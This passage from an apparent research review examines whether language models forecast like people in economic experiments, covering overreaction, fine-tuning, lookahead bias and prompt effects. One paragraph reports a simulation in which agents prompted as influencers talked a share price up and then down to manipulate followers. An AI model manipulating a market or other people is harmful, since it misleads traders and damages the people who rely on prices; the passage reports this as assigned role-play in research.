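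With accurate information or harmless market commentary, every order the three models placed moved the price towards the true value. When the researchers added commentary claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so these figures partly reflect how readily each model follows instructions in its prompt.

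## Whether models underreact and overreact to new data as people do

In a market where high forecasts raise the price, following the trend can be profitable, so it is hard to tell how much of it is a mistake. A cleaner test is to have people or models forecast a series they cannot influence, such as random numbers that a computer generates using a known formula. Researchers can then calculate the best forecast and measure how far each answer is from it.

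In forecasting experiments, people overreact to some news and underreact to other news. Language models should make the same mistakes if they learned to forecast from human text. If they forecast rationally, their mistakes should be small, or at least shrink as the models improve.

### Comparing errors with revisions

The standard test uses two forecasts of the same value, one from before the latest news and one from after it. The revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the error is the actual value minus the later forecast. Researchers collect many such pairs and fit a line:

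forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

If a series with a persistence of 0.5 is at its mean and a shock lifts it by 10, the best forecast for the next period rises from the mean to 5 above it. Someone who forecasts 8 above the mean has revised by 8 and will be wrong by −3 on average, so the slope of error on revision is −3/8, or −0.375. Someone who forecasts 3 has revised by 3 and will be wrong by +2 on average, a slope of about 0.67. A negative slope therefore means overreaction and a positive one underreaction. Someone who forecasts 5 has an average error of zero and a slope of zero.

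In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied this test to individual professional forecasters of 22 economic and financial series. The slopes were mostly negative, and more negative for series with low persistence. They credit the strategy behind the test to a 2015 paper by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko.

Economists who run the regression on a group's average forecast often find a positive slope instead. Both results can hold at once. Suppose only half of the forecasters hear about the shock in the example, and all of them overreact and forecast 8. The average forecast rises to 4 and the actual value is 5, so the average has underreacted although nobody who heard the news did. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that expectations move too little at first after the main business-cycle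 shocks and overshoot later. They explain this by a combination of scattered, noisy information and over-extrapolation.

The regression works badly for series with little persistence. If none of a shock carries over, a good forecaster always forecasts the mean and never revises, so there is no variation in revisions to fit a line to. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, therefore prefer to calculate the persistence that a person's forecasts imply. Someone who forecasts that a series now 10 above its mean will next be 8 above it behaves as if the persistence were 0.8.

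### People treat passing shocks as lasting

Most of the model studies copy one human experiment, published in its final form in *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023). Each participant saw a graph of 40 past values of a random series whose persistence was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In each of the next 40 rounds, participants forecast the next two values and then saw the first.

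People overreacted to the latest value, most strongly when the series had little persistence, and more at longer horizons. When persistence was 1, meaning every shock is permanent, their forecasts correctly implied a persistence close to 1. When persistence was 0, their forecasts still implied about 0.4. After a value 50 above the mean, they would therefore forecast 20 above it, when the best forecast is the mean. Students at MIT who understood the type of formula behind the series showed the same pattern.

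People adapt to the series they are watching, but only partly. Afrouzi and colleagues explain this by the effort of using past information, since the latest value comes to mind by itself but earlier ones are harder to recall. A language model has every past value in its prompt, so if it makes the same errors as people, the effort of recalling them is probably not the cause.

### Larger models and the true persistence

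Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave this task to six models from 2024 or earlier that could read charts. They compared three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with what they class as smaller versions from the same companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. It did this for five rounds, with one more value added to the chart each time. They used 100 random series for each of the six levels of persistence.

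The large models' forecasts of the next value implied a persistence close to the true one. The smaller models' forecasts, like people's, implied too much persistence, and the error was largest in the series with the lowest true persistence.

Bini and colleagues found the same split when they asked twelve models questions from classic psychology experiments. Of ten questions about beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, larger and newer models answered more like people. The researchers suspect that large models learn statistical facts better because they have more training data and computing power, but they did not test this.

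The large models did less well in two variants of the task. When they had to forecast five periods ahead, they overestimated persistence as people do. Part of the overestimate may come from the measure, which magnifies small errors at long horizons. For example, if a series with no persistence is now 10 above its mean, a forecast of 1 above the mean implies a persistence of 0.1 when it is for the next period, but 0.63 when it is for five periods ahead, because 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.1.

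In the other variant, the researchers told the models which type of formula produced the series. This made the large models' forecasts for the next period worse, although the same information had made no difference to people.

The comparison by size also does not show whether stronger models overreact less. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched as its flagship more than a year after the first GPT-4, was the one that overreacted.

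### A newer model that overreacts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025, two years after GPT-4. The model received the last 40 values as numbers instead of a chart. The slope of errors on revisions was negative at all six levels of persistence, and it moved steadily towards zero as persistence rose, from −0.456 at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. People's forecasts show the same pattern.

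The wording of the question may have encouraged overreaction. The researchers asked for the expected change in the series rather than its next value, because people who look at a graph seem to start from the last point. In a series with no persistence and a mean of 0, the correct answer after a value of 30 is a change of −30. A model that detects no clear trend and answers "about zero" is in effect forecasting 30 again.

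Always repeating the last value would give a slope of −0.5 in a series with no persistence, close to Qwen3-32B's −0.456. In a series with a persistence of 1, repeating the last value is the best forecast and would give a slope of zero. Qwen3-32B's slope there was −0.260, so it must have been doing something else. Adding about two-fifths of the latest change to the last value would give roughly that slope. Large random errors in the forecasts could too, since a forecast that is too high by accident both raises the revision and lowers the error.

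Chen and colleagues, who found that models expect the trends of individual shares to continue, also simulated sets of 12 monthly market returns in which the correlation between one month and the next ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. They then asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months. Its answers depended on the latest return almost equally whatever the correlation, with a coefficient of 6.6 for a correlation of 0.9, 6.4 for zero and 5.9 for −0.9.

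The researchers describe this as overreacting more when a series is less persistent, as people do. That is correct, but any forecaster who reacts the same way to every series would show this pattern. In the human experiment, the persistence implied by people's forecasts fell from about 1 to 0.4, while GPT-4o hardly adjusted. Twelve returns are too few to tell a correlation of 0 from one of 0.3. But a series with a correlation of −0.9 visibly jumps between high and low values, and GPT-4o still expected good months to continue.

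| Study | Models | What they saw | What they answered | Overreaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Three large and three smaller models | A chart of at least 40 values | The next values | Little in the large models one period ahead, human-like in the smaller ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 40 numbers | The next two changes | At every level of persistence |
| Chen and colleagues, simulated returns | GPT-4o | 12 numbers | Up, unchanged or down | Almost the same reaction to every series |

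The studies asked different questions and used different measures, so the choice of model may not explain the results. Size may still matter, since Qwen3-32B is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Reasoning may matter too, since Saxena and colleagues could produce or remove bubbles with Qwen3-14B by changing only that setting. A direct test would give large and small models the same series in the same form, with reasoning on and off.

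### Shares, where trends tend to reverse

Forecasting share returns is a harder test because biased forecasts lose money. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the shares in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected each to do the following week. The researchers gave the model only the shares' returns over the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates.

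GPT-4o gave more weight to recent returns than people did. It weighted the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before, compared with about three times for people. A measure that combines how strongly forecasts respond to past returns with how much of the weight falls on recent ones was 38.03 for GPT-4o and 12.19 for people. The real returns tended to reverse, so these forecasts tended to get the direction wrong.

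The people in the contests knew which companies they were ranking and could follow the news, which weakens the link between their rankings and past returns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model was three times as biased. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in the model's rankings and 4% in people's.

People reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o reacted most strongly to recent gains. The model extrapolated the same figures just as much when the researchers presented them as changes in companies' cash flow.

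The best evidence that the bias does not simply fade in stronger models comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked models to forecast the whole American market. Besides GPT-4o, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two reasoning models, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three models' forecasts had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with GPT-4o's, and the models extrapolated about as strongly as GPT-4o did. But a real market has no known best forecast, and the models might do better on a series whose formula they could work out from the data.

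### Instructions and retraining

If a model extrapolates only because it lacks instructions not to, a warning in the prompt might be enough to stop it. Gao and colleagues tried two additions to Qwen3-32B's prompt. One told the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor, and the other described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it.

They also retrained the model on about 30,000 forecasting questions, each paired with the best possible forecast. The method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts a small set of added parameters, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars. The table gives the slope of errors on revisions in each case, for series not used in training.

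| Persistence | Original model | Told it is a rational investor | Warned about extrapolation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The rational-investor role changed almost nothing. The warning helped most in persistent series, where people overreact least, and did little in series with no persistence. Retraining removed most of the bias at every level of persistence. The six slopes after retraining are all negative, so a little overreaction may remain, but none differs clearly from zero.

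Gao and colleagues conclude that the model learned the bias from its training text and that further training can correct it. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. The test series came from the same formula as the training examples, with the same mean, volatility and six levels of persistence, so the model may have learned only to forecast this family of series.

The regression also hides a weakness in the retrained model's longer forecasts, because it uses only the error of the later forecast. In series with no persistence, the best forecast is always 0, but the retrained model's forecasts for two periods ahead averaged 6, compared with 3 for the original model.

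The researchers ran the same exercise on S&P 500 companies, training the model on returns from 2001 to 2011 and testing it on 2016 to 2024. Before training, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the model's forecast for the next month by about 3.9 points. The rational-investor role increased this effect to 4.3 points, and the warning reduced it to 2.3. After training, the same increase in the latest return lowered the forecast by 1.2 points.

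In the actual data, it went with a next-month return about 0.5 points lower, so the retrained model predicted a reversal more than twice as large as the one that occurred. Retraining removed the trend chasing but made the forecasts far too high. They averaged 2.9% a month, while the shares returned 1.1%, the same as the original model's average forecast.

### Demand that shifts for good

People overreact to temporary shocks and can underreact to lasting ones. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested eleven models on both kinds of shock by rerunning a 2011 experiment by Kremer and colleagues, in which participants forecast a product's next-day demand from its past demand.

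Demand in this experiment changes through temporary shocks, which vanish the next day, and permanent ones, which shift its level for good. In the stable version there are only temporary shocks, so the best response to a surprise is to ignore it. In the unstable version most of each surprise lasts. The researchers summarise behaviour by a smoothing factor, α:

new forecast = last forecast + α × (latest demand − last forecast)

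The best α is 0 in the stable version and 0.94 in the unstable one. An α above the best value means overreaction, and one below it means underreaction.

| Forecasters | α, stable demand | α, unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.403 | 0.515 |
| GPT-4 | 0.164 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.261 |

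Suppose the last forecast was 100 and demand was 120. If demand is unstable, the best new forecast is about 119. People would forecast 118 and GPT-4 about 107. If demand is stable, the best forecast is still 100, but people would forecast 112 and GPT-4 about 103.

All eleven models overreacted to stable demand and underreacted to unstable demand, as people do, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a successful replication. But any α between 0 and 0.94 produces both results, so a model that used 0.3 for both kinds of demand would also pass. DeepSeek-V3 came close to this, with an α of 0.152 for stable demand and 0.261 for unstable demand.

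The four models reacted less than people in both versions of the experiment. This made them more rational than people when demand was stable and much less rational when it was unstable. For unstable demand, people were only 0.05 short of the best α, while GPT-4 was about 0.61 short. Zhang and colleagues write that models seem more rational than people in experiments with a single decision-maker, but in this experiment that was true only when demand was stable.

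Of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the human pattern, adjusting to the change in conditions about as much as people did. But its answers were distributed differently from people's, mainly in how widely they varied. None of the eleven models was a reasoning model, so the experiment did not test whether a model that works through the numbers before answering would tell lasting shocks from passing ones.

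These results also fit poorly with Qwen3-32B's overreaction at every level of persistence. In the demand experiment, the older Qwen2.5 72B underreacted to changes that mostly last. The wording of the tasks could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues asked for a change from the last value, which makes that value the starting point. A forecaster in the demand experiment decides how far to move from an earlier forecast, and one who moves cautiously will underreact.

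### Underreaction in the news

The earliest report of underreaction in a language model is Bybee's *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, which used GPT-3.5 and the *Wall Street Journal*. Bybee compared the model's answers for 1984 to 2021 with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of American economic forecasts. Economists have often found that the average forecast in this survey underreacts to news.

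For each period, Bybee subtracted the share of "decrease" answers from the share of "increase" answers, leaving out uncertain answers. The resulting figures moved with the professionals' revisions in all but two series. When he used them in the regression of errors on revisions, he found the same underreaction as in the survey.

This is weaker evidence about GPT-3.5 than it sounds, because the regression used the professionals' forecast errors. GPT-3.5 gave only a direction and a rough magnitude between 0 and 1, not numerical forecasts of inflation or output, so it had no forecast errors of its own. The result suggests that professionals are slow to absorb the kind of news that GPT-3.5 picked out of the newspaper.

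The model also read each article without seeing the others or its own earlier answers, so it could not revise those answers. Its monthly figure is an average of hundreds of answers, each based on one article. As the example of the half-informed forecasters showed, such an average can move slowly even if every answer overreacts.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests newer models on a more realistic version of the task. Four agents, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, estimated American economic figures shortly before their official release, and the researchers compared the estimates with the consensus of professional forecasters. The professionals were hard to beat on inflation because their consensus was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure in four of five months. Only GPT-5 matched the professionals on demand and inflation.

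The agents also tended to miss turning points, and Qwen3-235B sometimes got the direction of a change wrong because it started from out-of-date figures. An agent that searches for its own data can make errors like these because it did not find the latest figures or because it found them and gave them too little weight, and only the second is underreaction.

Newer models can match the size of people's belief revisions in areas where no forecast is right or wrong. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compares how much people and models change their beliefs after reading news headlines. Across headlines and political groups, GPT-5.2's revisions were closest in size to people's. Google's Gemma revised its beliefs in the same directions as people, but by less. The test measures only similarity to people, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would also share their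 mistakes when forecasting an economic series.

### Two pieces of news at once

In all these experiments the forecaster gets one kind of news. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, gave two kinds at once to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in the versions available in late 2025. Some agents played a 35-year-old forecasting household income, and others played a chief executive forecasting the firm's profits.

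Every agent started with an expected growth rate of 3%. It then received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about the national economy, each either +5% or −5%. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 30 times per model and role, for 720 trials in all.

Their benchmark is the Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining an earlier estimate with new, imprecise measurements. It gives more weight to more reliable measurements, and the weights on the earlier estimate and the measurements add up to one. The weights they estimated for the models add up to much more than one.

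| Role | Weight on | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Earlier expectation | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | Own news | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| | National news | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| | Total | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.34 |
| Chief executive | Earlier expectation | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | Own news | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.57 |
| | National news | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| | Total | 1.86 | 2.72 | 1.95 |

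Agents mostly gave more weight to their own news than to national news, though for DeepSeek-V3's households the two weights were practically equal. Chief executives reacted more than households to both kinds. After two pieces of good news, GPT-4o's households expected growth of 7.02% on average, higher than any of the three figures they had seen (3%, 5% and 5%). This is a clear overreaction by the Kalman benchmark, which is a weighted average of those figures and so cannot exceed 5%.

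But the benchmark assumes that the 5% is an estimate of the same growth rate as the 3%. The prompt presents the 5% as an "update", and an agent could reasonably add it to the 3% it already expected. The DeepSeek-V3 agents playing chief executives evidently did, because they answered exactly 8% in all 30 trials with two pieces of good news.

The same ambiguity affects the reaction to bad news. GPT-4o's households raised their forecast by 4.02 points after two good signals and cut it by 7.95 after two bad ones, which Wang and Liu compare with human loss aversion. But if the news is a growth rate, +5% is only 2 points above the earlier expectation, while −5% is 8 points below it. A forecaster who averaged the news with that expectation would cut the forecast four times as much after bad news as they would raise it after good news.

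The experiment also shows little about how far the agents discounted their earlier expectation. That expectation was 3% in every trial, so the estimated weight on it is the average of an agent's answers divided by 3. An agent that reacts more to bad news than to good gets a low weight even if it never ignored the 3%. The experiment had no human participants, so the comparison with people relies on findings from other research.

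Wang and Liu also retrained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples of rational forecasts, and report that this reduced its biases but did not remove them. The benchmark they describe puts a weight of 0.4 on the earlier expectation, 0.4 on the household's own news and 0.2 on national news. When both pieces of news were good, the retrained model always answered 6%, while the benchmark gives 4.2%. When only the household's own news was good, it always answered 4% rather than 2.2%, and when only the national news was good, it always answered 2% rather than 0.2%.

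Keeping the whole 3% and adding 0.4 of the agent's own news and 0.2 of the national news gives exactly those answers. The training examples may therefore have followed this rule instead of the stated benchmark. If so, the households learned the rule almost perfectly, and the remaining "bias" came from the examples. The result would then be consistent with that of Gao and colleagues, who removed most of the overreaction in Qwen3-32B by retraining it.

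## How recall of published experiments, prompts and settings affect the results

GPT-4o Mini badly overpriced a share in Ouyang and Sui's call market but formed no bubble in the pension-fund market. Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when researchers switched off its reasoning. A human-like or rational result may therefore depend on how researchers tested the model, not only on the model itself. A model may recall the published experiment, be affected by its settings or follow hints in its instructions. It may also look unlike people because every participant in its market is a copy of the same model.

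### Models that recognise the experiment

The human results from the pension-fund market were published in 2008, so they may be in the training text of any language model. To look for signs of this, Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' explanations for terms such as "Hommes", "learning-to-forecast" and "previous experiments". They also showed each model the instructions and asked which experiment they came from, what its main result was and how high its bubbles rose. They asked each question five times.

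| Model | Telling words | Named the experiment | Knew the main result | Knew the bubbles' height | Price in its own markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Bubble every time |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Exactly 60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | Yes | Yes | No | Very close to 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Near 60, slightly unsteady |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | No | Almost exactly 60 |
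| The other ten | No | No | No | No | Bubbles with four models, none with six |

The models generally guessed that the bubbles peaked at 100 to 300, but the true figure was close to 1,000. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in o3's roughly 1,800 explanations, mostly in reasoning about how to earn more. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the equation that sets the price, which was not in its prompt.

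Saxena and colleagues argue that recall does not drive their main results. No model recalled details such as the ceiling on forecasts, and none reproduced the human prices exactly. Qwen3-14B, the closest match to people, showed no sign of recalling the experiment. The researchers accept that recall weakens the case for using o3 as a stand-in for people, although o3 also formed bubbles.

This defence covers models that might imitate the human participants. Recall could also move a model toward the correct price, because anyone who knows the paper knows that the asset is worth 60. All three models that kept the price at or very near 60 showed some recall, so the data cannot fully separate capability from memory. But a capable model doesn't need to remember the answer, because it can work it out by dividing one number in the prompt by another. o3 also knew the experiment as well as any model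 did, yet it drove the price far above 60.

Both checks also detect only knowledge that a model states. A small model that cannot name the paper may still have learned from its training text that prices in such experiments tend to overshoot.

### A test for lookahead bias

Memory is a more direct problem when models forecast real events, because the training text may contain the outcome. Economists call this lookahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan, who later retrained Qwen3-32B, offer a statistical test for it in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025).

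One example is a headline from 28 July 2020 reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on a government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day's coverage reported a further surge. A model trained on both articles can classify the first as good news for the share price by recalling the second, without any reasoning.

The test first measures how familiar a text is to the model. A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Common words such as "the" get high probabilities in any text, but a rare name or number is more likely to get one if the model has seen the text before. The test therefore scores a text by the geometric mean of the lowest 20% of its token probabilities. A ten-token headline whose two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 scores 0.02. A headline of the same length with 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.2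 and is more likely to come from the training text.

This score is an imperfect detector of training data. In earlier tests, it ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then ask the model for forecasts and fit this equation:

outcome = a × forecast + b × familiarity + c × (forecast × familiarity)

A positive c means that the forecasts predict outcomes better when the text is familiar, which points to memory. Suppose the model's forecast is the best forecast possible without memory of the outcome, plus a share L of the surprise, the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. Its error is then (1 − L) times the surprise, so a model that remembers half of the surprise has half the error of one that remembers none. If L rises with familiarity, so does accuracy.

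Gao and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.3, using 91,361 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. A rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. When familiarity was one standard deviation higher, this difference was 0.077 points larger, an increase of about two-fifths. Controlling for the model's confidence made little difference to the results.

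In a second task, the model read the openings of companies' earnings calls and forecast their investment two quarters later. Familiarity strengthened these forecasts too. The paper reports an increase of 19% of the original effect, but its own figures, an increase of 0.149 points and an original effect of 0.324 points, imply 46%.

Familiar headlines might simply be easier to interpret, for instance because they report routine events in standard phrases. The researchers therefore repeated the test using Llama 2, released in July 2023, on headlines from September 2023 to December 2024, which the model could not have seen. The coefficient c was positive for headlines from the training period but slightly negative and not significantly different from zero for the later ones, which supports the memory explanation. They could not run this check on the earnings calls because Llama 2 did not reproduce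 the basic result on them.

The test is hard to apply to the experiments in dispute. It needs the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its prompt. OpenAI does not release these, so the test cannot check GPT-4o Mini's forecasts of the S&P 500. The test also needs texts that differ in familiarity, but every run of a laboratory market uses the same instructions. The agents' own forecasts determine the price in these markets, so a model can recall the general pattern but not the next price.

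*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses other checks for recall in forecasts of currency returns. One compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over the period that only GPT-4o's training text covers. Another builds a portfolio from the model's recalled returns alone, then tests whether the model's forecasts add anything to that portfolio. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* avoids recall by collecting every estimate before the official figure exists.

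### Memory and temperature

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the Amsterdam markets with every combination of three memory settings (1, 3 and 5 earlier answers) and three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Memory, which carries over the reasoning behind an agent's earlier answers, strongly affected GPT-4's results. Its prices settled under both positive and negative feedback with a memory of 3 or 5, but under neither with a memory of 1. In that setting, its forecasts under negative feedback stayed so far from the prices that the researchers could not estimate a forecasting rule. Temperature had less effect. GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly under positive feedback as memory and temperature rose.

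With a memory of 1, GPT-4 failed in a market where people succeed within about ten rounds. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues highlight a memory of 3 and a temperature of 1 because that combination seemed to match the human markets best, so some of the resemblance between GPT-4 and people comes from the choice of settings. The difference in trend following between the two kinds of market is more reliable evidence, since it appeared at nearly all the settings.

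Saxena and colleagues chose a memory of 2 and a temperature of 1, then tried other values with three of their models. Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 at every setting, and OLMO-Instruct never formed a bubble. Qwen3-14B formed one in 56 of 58 markets, and both exceptions came at a temperature of 0.3 with a memory of 4. But the settings changed how closely Qwen3-14B matched people. The table shows the share of its agents that made biased forecasts. Among people, the share was 69%.

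| Memory | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 73% | 77% |

Most of these figures come from only four or five markets, but memory has a similar effect at each temperature. The interquartile range of prices was 214 in the human markets. For Qwen3-14B, it was 279 at the researchers' chosen settings and 457 at a temperature of 0.3 with the same memory. The settings hardly affect whether this model forms a bubble, but they do affect how closely the bubble resembles a human one.

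### Prompts that enlarge or shrink bubbles

Ouyang and Sui tested how much instructions can move prices in their call market, where the share is worth 14. For each of their twenty patterns of reasoning, they wrote one prompt that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and gave every agent in the market the same prompt. Without any of these prompts, the average price was 16.96.

| Pattern | Average price if the prompt encourages it | Average price if the prompt discourages it |
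|---|---|---|
| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following momentum | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

These numbers must be prices, because the figure without a prompt is the same in every row and the researchers compare the numbers with the share's value. The paper's text, however, describes them as the strength of each pattern.

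The prompt about a new era nearly tripled the overpricing, from 2.96 to 8.53, and the prompt against extrapolation cut it by three-quarters. Most prompts had much smaller effects. Only four of the twenty encouraging prompts raised the price by a statistically significant amount, and the prompt encouraging extrapolation was not one of them. Nine of the discouraging prompts lowered it significantly, though two only narrowly met the threshold for significance.

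The standard prompt told every agent that it was a rational, profit-maximising trader and that the share was worth 14, but bubbles still formed. Calling a model rational also made little difference to Qwen3-32B's forecasts or to the agents in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment. Specific instructions worked better, but it is unclear which part of them worked, because the discouraging prompts also steered agents towards fundamentals. The one against momentum, for example, told them to prioritise the share's constant value. Testing a prompt that only repeated the value of 14 would show whether that reminder was enough.

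Ouyang and Sui take these responses as a sign that the agents do more than repeat their training text, but a model that has read about momentum traders can imitate one when asked. The experiment shows that instructions can create or remove a bubble, which is useful to anyone who deploys trading agents, but it is weaker evidence of how the agents would behave without those instructions.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira builds simulated stock markets in which a short prompt gives each agent its strategy, such as "You are a momentum trader who follows price trends." In slides for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), he reports that the agents stick to their assigned strategies even when doing so loses them money, and that they try to make money only if the prompt tells them to. Depending on the mix of agents, the market produces bubbles or prices that react too little.

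In one of his simulations, agents could post messages. He assigned two of the nine to be influencers who try to manipulate the market and four to be followers who are open to social influence. The influencers talked the price up from its fundamental value of 28 to 30.80, then said it was too high, and it fell. Since the roles already prescribed most of this behavior, the simulation is good evidence that models can play assigned roles, but not that they would manipulate a market on their own initiative.

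Assigned roles also make it hard to compare agents with people. Participants in the human experiments received a job, such as adviser to a pension fund, but chose their own strategies. If a researcher assigns the agents' strategies, the outcome mainly reflects the researcher's choice of traders.

### The same traders under different rules

The rules of trade can matter as much as the instructions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested the same agents in one small market under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once a round. The largest possible total gain was 120 a round, which required three trades.

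Chupilkin ran ten five-round markets for each model under each of five designs. One was a call market, and another was a double auction that gave each agent one turn per round. In the posted-offer market, sellers set fixed prices and each buyer picked one or passed. The posted-bid market reversed these roles. In bargaining, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random, and each side named one price. The table gives the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved.

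| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

The best and worst of the five sets of rules are 32 points apart on average, and the best and worst models, averaged over all five, are 24 points apart. The ranking of the models also depends on the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash was perfect in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the worst in the call market and second best in the double auction, so an experimenter who used only one of these markets would have misjudged both models.

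The split of the gains also depended on which side posted the prices under the market's rules. Buyers took 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and only 14% when buyers did. The side that set the prices made its offers too generous, much as GPT-5.4 did in Struski and colleagues' double auction when it opened at its own limit price.

Chupilkin's study had no human participants, and economists expect people's results to differ between these rules too, so the models' sensitivity to the rules is not in itself a departure from human behaviour. But that sensitivity means that results from one market design don't show how a model behaves in general, and it may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked rational in one call market and less so in another.

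### Why copies of one model vary less than people

Repeated markets of identical agents usually end the same way, unlike human markets. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, the agents' final portfolios were also more alike than people's. The researchers advise against using models in place of human participants, or even to pilot human experiments.

Raising the temperature adds random variation to each forecast, but it doesn't reproduce the lasting differences between people in the Amsterdam markets. Someone there with a trend coefficient of 0.97 pushed the price along its trend round after round. Suppose instead that six copies of a model all forecast the last price plus 0.67 times the last change, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 3. The errors largely cancel out, so the average forecast's error has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. The errors are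 also new each round, so an agent that happens to forecast a large change in one round is no more likely than the others to do so in the next.

Temperature also cannot produce answers to which the model assigns almost no probability. Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 at every temperature that Saxena and colleagues tried. Copies of each of the other models gave different answers, but this rarely changed how a market ended. People's answers are not always more scattered than models' answers. For four of the five models whose markets formed bubbles, the agents' shared error was larger than the differences between them, and the human bubbles followed a similar pattern.

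Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggested giving each copy a different background, which should create more lasting differences. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides some evidence on whether it does. The study compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new type of AI model that reads a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing text.

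One test used a survey that asked American households how they would adjust their spending if their future earnings rose or fell by 10%. The researchers gave the models the age, sex, education, income and other details of 1,000 respondents, then measured the distance between the models' answers and people's, where zero is a perfect match. Spreading the answers evenly over the seven options would score 0.66. All but two of the language models scored between 1.22 and 2.47, worse than an even spread, because they kept choosing the same few answers. Personal details were therefore not enough to make the models' answers as varied as people's. The four leading decision models were closer to people than any of the language models.

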